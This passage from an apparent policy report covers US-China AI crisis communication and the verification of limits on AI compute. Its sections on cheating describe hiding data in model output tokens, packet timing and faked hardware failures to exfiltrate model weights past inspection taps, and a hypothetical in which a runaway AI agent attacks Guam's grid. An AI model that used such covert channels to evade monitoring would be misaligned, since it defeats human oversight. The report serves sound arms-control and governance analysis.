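*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue built around the line. Officials would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set up procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea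 and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks between the two countries can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in the talks.

The maritime talks have been useful for reviewing accidents. In September 2001, officers met in Guam to discuss a collision between two aircraft five months earlier. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022, when tension over Taiwan was at its highest for years, and they resumed only in April 2024. A dialogue on the same model could help governments prevent a crisis or learn from one, but it might be unavailable during the crisis itself.

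### What happened when Washington called?

The American and Chinese governments have had a hotline since 1998 and a separate defence line since 2008. Both have a poor record.

In May 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Calls on the hotline went unanswered, and President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin for a week. Calls went unanswered again in April 2001, when an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days.

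The newer defence line did no better. When Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China called off several military dialogues. It never formally suspended the defence line but left it dormant. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the line. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese army did not connect the call.

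Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel because they think military lines are more exposed to political quarrels. The record only weakly supports this. The line that failed in 1999 and 2001 was the general hotline between the capitals, which predated the defence line. In 2022 China broke off climate talks as well as military ones.

Ruhl cites a reported success. In autumn 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election, and General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, told his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. That reassurance was given in private. In the other cases the two countries were quarrelling in public, and any Chinese official who answered would have had to say something about the quarrel.

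The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based largely on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and discussions with Chinese participants, gives several reasons for Beijing's silences. China's top leaders may need to agree among themselves before anybody replies. Intelligence reaches them through separate channels, and junior officials are slow to pass on bad news. American officials often misread the delay, and the manual advises them not to treat it as a hostile act. Some Chinese military thinkers also argue that keeping Washington uncertain helps deter it. If that view prevails in a crisis, Beijing may leave a call unanswered on purpose.

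This record suggests that written notices would work better than phone calls. An official who answers the phone has to speak, and few would want to do that before Xi had settled on a position. Anyone can read a notice without committing the government to a reply. Notices would also be faster, because calls on the defence line have to be arranged 48 hours ahead, according to Elmgren and Koh.

### A blackout during a Taiwan crisis

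Suppose China is holding large naval exercises around Taiwan and American warships are sailing towards the island. Before dawn, the power fails across Guam, which has important American bases. Microsoft found Chinese hackers in computer networks there in 2023.

In the first hour the bases switch to generators, and engineers find that somebody is sending false commands to the grid's circuit breakers. By the second hour they suspect an AI agent, because the intruder changes its method within seconds whenever they block it. The agent uses a Chinese model and rented servers in Singapore, which is weak evidence of who is responsible because anybody can download the model and rent the servers.

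American officials must now decide whether to use the channel. The blackout fits Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident, but half the people in the room think it is an act of war, which the channel is not meant to handle. If the two governments had already agreed to use the channel whenever the origin is unknown, the notice could go out at once. Otherwise the argument might take up the third hour. Some officials would also object that a notice would confirm to the Chinese army that Guam has lost power. The notice could leave out the bases and give only the time of the failure, the type of equipment and some features of the agent's traffic.

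Software in Beijing returns a receipt within seconds, so the Americans know that the line works but not whether anyone important has read the message.

Between the fourth and eighth hours, a duty officer in Beijing consults the Cyberspace Administration. Neither is likely to know what the Chinese army's hackers are doing. They could reply in good faith that China is not responsible and be wrong, or they could wait for approval from above and leave Washington without a reply. American commanders move aircraft away from Guam in case missiles follow. Chinese radar operators see the aircraft take off and may conclude that an attack is coming. The AI channel cannot clear this up because it carries only technical facts about AI. If the Pentagon asked for a call on the defence line in the first hour, the call could take place on the third day. The old hotline is still available, but Beijing may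 not answer.

The best reply would arrive around the eighth hour. Chinese engineers report that the same agent has broken into a power company in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and send a sample of its traffic. CAISI could quickly compare the samples. The Americans should have left a few details out of their notice, because Chinese officials might have copied anything in it. If the Chinese sample contains the missing details, China has seen the agent. This makes a criminal gang or a runaway agent more likely, because few governments would attack their own power supply. The agent could still be a Chinese one that got out of control.

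By the twelfth hour the two sides could be helping each other contain the agent. If some of its servers are in China, Chinese officials can order them shut down, and the Americans can watch the traffic stop. That would be more convincing than a denial, although a government that controlled the agent could also shut down the servers.

After a day, power is back in Guam, but investigators still expect to take weeks to identify who was responsible. Members of Congress want immediate retaliation. If the channel has worked, the president knows that China was attacked too, or at least that its engineers helped. If Beijing has sent only an automatic receipt, the president knows little more than on the first morning. Officials who had decided in advance not to read anything into a day's silence would be less likely to recommend a strike by mistake.

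The channel would be far more useful if the blackout had been in Fujian and the agent had escaped from an American laboratory. Washington would then have the information Beijing needed and could send it without waiting for an answer. Chinese officials might not believe the escape was an accident, but within minutes they could test Washington's instructions for stopping the agent.

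## How could limits on AI development be checked?

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI development. If they ever do, each will want evidence that the other is complying, and much of that evidence will have to come from inside the other's data centres. Engineers have spent several years working on ways to collect it without exposing other confidential information.

Most proposals start with chips because few companies can make them and because model weights and algorithms are much harder to count. Developers need thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

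*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any stock of chips large enough to break an agreement must be supervised. Governments would therefore have to track new chips as they leave the factory, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and check what declared chips are being used for. The paper compares eight detailed proposals and finds that most concentrate on checking declared chips, although the search for undeclared ones is likely to fail first.

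### Tracking new chips

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which inspectors would record each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging until it was installed at a known site. Governments would normally refuse transfers to countries outside the agreement, and a factory that rejected tracking would have to stop production.

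Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work for some years, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a few plants. However, the scheme does not include a way for Washington and Beijing to check each other's enforcement at home. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes chips for Huawei that inspectors in Taiwan would never see. This gap in monitoring is small today because Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia, but closing it would mean letting inspectors into Chinese factories.

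Inspectors would also have to confirm that chips stay where their owners installed them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to do this. Inspectors could immediately start visiting sites to count the chips and install security cameras. Alternatively, each chip could answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This would show only roughly where a chip is, so a nervous government might prefer it to a visit. But the chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send false replies from somewhere else.

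Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A rule about large buildings would not cover a run that used 20 small ones.

### Checking a declared data centre

Suppose China declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and says it uses them only to run finished models for customers. American inspectors want to confirm this, but the Chinese operator wants to keep its models and its customers' messages secret. The most complete plan for meeting both needs is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

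The operator first declares its chips and the models, code and data they use. Inspectors count the chips, look for undeclared cables and radio transmitters, and arrange for guards and cameras to watch who goes in. Every remaining cable to the outside world passes through a network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it. On a fibre-optic cable, the tap can be little more than a piece of glass that diverts some of the light. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of boundary a "digital perimeter".

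The tap calculates hashes of the traffic, like those Anthropic published to prove what Mythos had found, and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The operator stores the original traffic and can't later substitute a more innocent-looking record, because its hash wouldn't match the one the inspectors hold.

Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random and ask for the records they were computed from. The operator feeds these records into a small, isolated group of computers, which repeats the work. The inspectors receive only the answer both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the declared model produced the text.

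*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains how to check a language model's output by repeating the computation. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a random number helps decide each one. If the operator has recorded the seed that generated those numbers, the same model with the same settings should choose the same tokens again. The computers doing the check count the mismatches. They already have the complete text, so they can check every position at once, which is much faster than writing it again.

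Random checks are powerful because the number needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in 1,000. By the same formula, an operator who falsified only one in 10,000 would escape detection 73 per cent of the time. If inspectors repeated the 3,200 checks every month, they would have a 98 per cent chance of catching that operator within a year.

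Sampling shows whether the operator recorded its work honestly, but it doesn't reveal undeclared computing whose results stay inside the building. To detect that, inspectors would use power meters to estimate the chips' total computing and compare it with the declared jobs. If the declared jobs explain only 80 per cent of the electricity, the operator has to account for the rest.

### How an operator might cheat

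The taps contain chips, and neither government would trust a chip the other had made. Cankaya and colleagues address this by letting each side watch the other's equipment. A second piece of glass on the cable to the inspectors gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.

The taps also have to stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Internet data carries labels containing randomly chosen numbers, and an operator could choose numbers that encode part of a secret model, so each tap overwrites them. Whoever picked the replacements could hide a message too, so both sides help choose them. Each side commits to a secret number before either number is revealed, and the tap combines the two. The tap also releases traffic on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets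 could carry a code.

The largest remaining leak is in the text that the AI model writes. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so a repeated run does not always match the original exactly, and the checkers have to tolerate a few mismatches. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. That estimate assumes the operator controls all the output, but even a tenth of the rate would be serious.

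Operators could close most of this gap by making their models run identically every time. DeepSeek has already published software that does this, apparently with little loss of speed. Other ways to smuggle data out are much less useful. An operator who signalled by faking hardware failures could send about 1,000 bits a day, so sending a one-terabyte model would take millions of years.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside cables would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's total cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps on the links between chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $20 million to $150 million. These could reveal a secret training run while it was happening, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. But the links are so fast that inspectors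 would probably have to sample the traffic, and many of the shortest links are copper wires, which are much harder to tap than glass fibre.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder check that would need no access to the operator's code. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still send out text answers, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. This would suit a simple ban on large training runs. It would be less effective against newer training methods in which a model spends much of its time generating answers to practice problems, since that looks much like serving customers.

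Cankaya argues that imperfect checks can still deter cheating. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it has to evade every check, because being caught once is enough to expose it. It will be deterred if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than what it expects to gain. If cheating is worth 10 and the loss from exposure is 100, any probability above 10 per cent is enough.

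The threat of later punishment works well against modest violations. But a government that expects secret AI to give it a permanent lead may think no punishment could outweigh the gain. Inspectors would then have to find the project early enough for others to stop it.

False alarms could also wreck an agreement. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce several alarms daily. A failed check could result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, with more disclosed at each one, to reach a finding of error or malice. Cankaya cites the American government's mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 as an example of what overconfidence in ambiguous technical evidence can lead to.

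### Which checks are ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of checks. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each layer could eventually provide strong evidence on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it could expose cheating | Readiness |
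|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a protected log of what they run | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Traffic does not match the declared work | Needs new equipment and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total activity exceeds the declared work | Needs research, and trusted computers for repeating work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a violation | Could start with little preparation |
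| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the records | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal a project | Governments already do this |

The checks available now are those that rely on people. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 78 per cent. They would not be fully independent, however, because a small and loyal team would make all three less likely to succeed. Staff in an authoritarian country also take a much bigger risk by talking to foreigners, and Baker and colleagues say that protecting whistleblowers from their own governments still needs work.

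Estimates of how soon the technical checks could be ready differ. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, although they think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor, suitable for existing chips, in under two years. Cankaya and colleagues aim for a system that governments could install within weeks or months, using parts that factories already make. Stock exchanges, including Germany's, already use fast network taps. But Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated their device in software, at 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre often carries 100 billion. They have good reasons to think that proper hardware would close the gap, but nobody has yet built the device and had experts attack it.

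Scher and Thiergart add that access can often replace technology. An agreement can do without many of the sensors if inspectors can examine the machines and read the code in person. Governments in a hurry could therefore start with very intrusive inspections and relax them as better equipment became available, though these are the inspections they are least likely to accept.

A government can check limits more easily inside its own country because it can use companies' records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much electricity the chips consume. A company could warn regulators when a customer approached a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's code. A rival country would find these records much less reassuring, since a government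 that wanted to cheat could order its companies to falsify them.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November, sorts verification methods by whether they rely on human oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure. The 12 contributors, who include Lu Chuanying and Jeffrey Ding, say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies. They also discuss how to do this research in a way that both sides trust. That could matter as much as the equipment, because Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt a device that only Americans had tested.

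### The first pilots

Amodo's pilot combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with a method for comparing repeated outputs despite the chips' rounding differences. Amodo hopes to make it possible to check, among other claims, that a training run is following agreed code and data.

Before repeating a job, inspectors may want to wipe a machine's memory so that nothing undeclared is still running there. In Amodo's first test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. At that speed, nobody could wipe a busy data centre often, so engineers will have to speed up the process or rely more on other checks.

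Amodo also grades the whole field's progress. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the algorithms have made significant progress, but most of the other work needed for a working system has not. Amodo rates the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Nobody had begun attacking the repeat-the-work method to test it.

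Lucid Computing is piloting monitoring equipment on two servers, with 16 H100 chips between them, at a government-funded research institute in Europe while the servers do their normal work. The equipment has to establish where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared jobs and which model they are running. The institute's team will try faking power readings, tampering with hardware and sending data by a hidden route, and Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance.

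The project is due to last 18 months and has targets but no results yet. The equipment is meant to detect when somebody moves a chip or sends more data than allowed, and to estimate computing from electricity use to within 10 per cent. That accuracy would be good enough for a small cluster, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a consistent 10 per cent error could hide the work of 10,000 of them.

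Lucid Computing admits that its system will not be a "treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and it can't provide any information about chips that their owner never declared. Lucid also lets researchers test power, network and physical checks for free at a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish the results. The site began with one cabinet and can't run large training jobs.

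### Looking for hidden data centres

A search for undeclared chips would begin with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for. That alarmingly high number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

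Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located just 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for very large data centres that it could confirm from public sources.

The next step is to look for large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and removing that much heat takes conspicuous machinery.

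| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. Their conclusion rests on a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program that uses public images. Still, smaller data centres are likely to be harder to find, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

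Electricity records have the same weakness. Chips run day and night, so a data centre's demand is unusually steady. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories have steady demand too, so inspectors would have to visit many innocent sites. Worldwide, there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but it would struggle to visit every one above 0.1 megawatts. Even the larger count leaves out ordinary buildings with a container of chips in the basement.

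All these estimates assume the owner isn't trying to hide the site. A government could put its chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, and could order the electricity company to alter its records. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might then escape detection, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Human sources would matter most in those cases. Building a hidden site for 100,000 chips takes electricians, suppliers and guards as well as engineers, and any of them might reveal it. A site for 1,000 chips needs far fewer people. In this respect, AI looks harder to check than nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes large and unusual plants, yet Iraq and others still hid whole programmes from inspectors.

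If chip tracking worked, searching would become easier over time, because no new chips could reach hidden sites and the chips already there would age and break. The first few years of an agreement would therefore be the most dangerous, unless better algorithms made the old chips more useful faster than they wore out.

### From 290 days to 29

Suppose an agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used this threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. A state that wants to cheat hides 10,000 H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum.

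Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. That leaves most of a year to find the project through satellites, spies or whistleblowers before it finishes.

If researchers discovered methods that could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the same chips would finish in 29 days. The table shows how long other combinations would take.

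| Operations needed for the same capability | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If inspectors visited suspicious sites every three months, a 290-day training run would span about three visits, but a 29-day run could begin and end between two of them. The cheating state could also use the improvement to hide better, by training the model on 1,000 chips over the original 290 days at a site too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

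Better methods also make the limit easier to avoid. The new run takes only 10^25 operations, which is below the limit of 10^26, so the state could carry it out openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes just over two years. To keep banning the same models, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

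Progress also comes in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth nearly two years of progress. A similar invention could make a treaty's threshold obsolete within months, possibly without the inspectors knowing.

Some proposals also limit computing speed. Anthony Aguirre's plan, one of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would ban training runs above 10^27 operations and any computer system faster than 10^20 operations a second. A developer who obeyed the speed limit would need at least 116 days to reach the banned total. A similar plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues sets the speed limit ten times lower, which raises the minimum to more than three years. These limits would guarantee some warning at declared sites, but better training methods would make them less effective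 too.

Four of the proposals set a compute threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A high threshold exempts most developers, but better methods make it obsolete within a few years. A low threshold lasts longer but requires inspectors to supervise far more sites from the start.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. Its draft treaty, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, has the lowest threshold of the four. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

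The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without the rest of the world, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Member states would find existing chips and move them to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most small businesses and hobbyists. At the speed used in the worked example, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the level that requires monitoring and nearly five years to reach the banned level. That margin is comfortable with current methods, but if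 methods improved tenfold, the same chips could produce the equivalent of a banned model in six months.

To prevent such gains, the treaty would also have governments outlaw research on more powerful AI and on ways to evade the inspections. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so intelligence agencies could keep track of them and inspectors could interview them. For the medium-sized training runs that need approval, developers could use only methods on an agreed list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

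The research ban is the most objectionable part of the plan, because a government that enforced it would be policing ideas and could use the same powers to silence critics or favour certain companies. But it is also the most necessary part, because without some restraint on research, as the worked example shows, a treaty would have to tighten its limits every year until they covered ordinary computers.

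The draft has also become dated in the year since MIRI published it. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before anyone had trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because controls would otherwise have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that such a model exists or soon will. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need inspectors to check how AI models are being used, and only the more ambitious monitoring systems would let them do that.

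Inspections would also do little to stop a state that broke the treaty openly. It would still have the chips, so it could expel the inspectors and start training at once. A data centre as large as Colossus 2, which has the capacity of more than a million H100s, could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days, leaving other governments almost no time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might delay this danger by a decade or more, but decided that keeping them for useful work was worth the risk. Their treaty relies on sanctions and, if those fail, on members disrupting the forbidden project by other means.

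MIRI's proposed treaty would stop the race if both powers kept to it. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledge that there is no political will to do so. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding limits in stages.

### What the developers asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison 2026). OpenAI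 also supported the idea as a company, saying that AI development might one day move so fast that the world would need to pace it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party. They did not ask for a pause. Each company wants an outsider to confirm that its rivals have slowed down too. The two governments face the same problem on a larger scale, without a government above them that could enforce a solution.

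The companies have since given outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

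These arrangements are the closest thing AI has to resident inspectors, and they show that a developer can keep working while outsiders are on site. They could also give people the inside knowledge of frontier laboratories that a future inspectorate would need. But the evaluators are there at the companies' invitation, and METR still had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report. American officials could ask to see that evidence in private, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to show it to a Chinese inspector.

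## Why might states refuse limits that would benefit them all?

Even if Anthropic were keeping every safety rule, it might not want a Chinese inspector to read METR's evidence, because the evidence that shows its compliance could also help a competitor build better models. Governments face the same problem with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states keep arming when an agreement would leave them all better off.

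If two rivals each build 100 missiles, both are poorer and neither is much safer than before. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse limits that would prevent this because of the transparency-security trade-off: inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that an enemy can use. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each state suspects the other would sign an agreement and then arm in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, because without the trade-off, a state that was keeping its word could prove it by letting its rival look anywhere at any time, and inspectors cost far less than missiles.

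### When no level of openness will do

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm while its rival watches. In each period the first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work secretly on a new weapon, an effort that costs money and may fail. The rival can offer concessions in return for restraint. It can also respond to cheating with sanctions, war or an arms build-up of its own, all of which are costly.

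For an agreement to hold, each side must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other would not gain from it. But neither side can learn so much about the other that it would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

A made-up example shows how the tests can conflict. Suppose each month of secret work costs a state 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing the weapon, which would leave the state 50 better off than if its rival caught it. The expected gain from a month's cheating is then 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. But the state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 20, if its rival detects the work or if the weapon appears. If τ is the chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which exceeds 4 when τ is above 11 per cent. If the state could arm faster, with a 30 per cent chance of success each month, the expected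 loss would exceed the gain only if τ were above 57 per cent.

Now suppose that inspections with more than a 40 per cent chance of detecting the work would expose so many weaknesses that the rival would rather attack. The slow-arming state can accept any level between 11 and 40 per cent. For the fast-arming state, the minimum is above 40 per cent, so there is no agreement, even though both sides would have gained from one. AI is probably closer to the fast-arming case, because better training methods keep shortening the time a hidden project would need.

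Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state could open everything to its rival at no risk to itself.

### Palaces, cupboards and missile factories

Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, yet his officials went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons, and the office responsible for concealing the programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded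 in 2003.

This danger was not Iraq's only reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, although Coe and Vaynman conclude that it was. They themselves report that Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have prevented that.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build, usually in the open, so the powers could check on each other through spies and newspapers. Air forces and armies were harder to check, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers and any man of military age was a potential soldier. Limits on these would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying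 on a British promise of help against Germany, and might have stopped believing in it if inspectors had revealed the shortage.

During the Cold War, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then decided they could not accept them because Soviet inspectors would have had access to American stealth technology. The INF Treaty became possible after both sides settled for less intrusive inspections. At a missile factory, for instance, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

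Together these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has mattered in some very large cases. It is harder to show that the trade-off was decisive in each, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can say that inspectors might be spies.

### Where AI falls

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily an outsider can distinguish the military and civilian uses of 24 weapons technologies, from firearms to satellites, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a closer look reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

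| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with or without inspectors | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on spying or restricted visits |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used in both the military and the civilian economy, and whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. The only agreement they find in this category is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

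A technology can become easier or harder to limit over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 when the Americans asked to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so SALT I could do without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better spy satellites, but both changes probably helped. Satellite technology, however, became harder to limit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and three rounds of talks ended without an agreement.

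Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The difference between a model that plans deliveries and one that plans air strikes lies inside the software, so inspectors would need to examine the system itself. Because banks, laboratories, drones and intelligence agencies will all depend on similar systems, inspecting one would reveal something about the others. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They excluded inventions that only improve other weapons, as electricity does.

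The forecast is also about AI in general, while most proposed agreements are about compute. A large cluster of chips is conspicuous, but it may switch between commercial and intelligence work within a day. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places it somewhere between a missile silo, which satellites can identify, and a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

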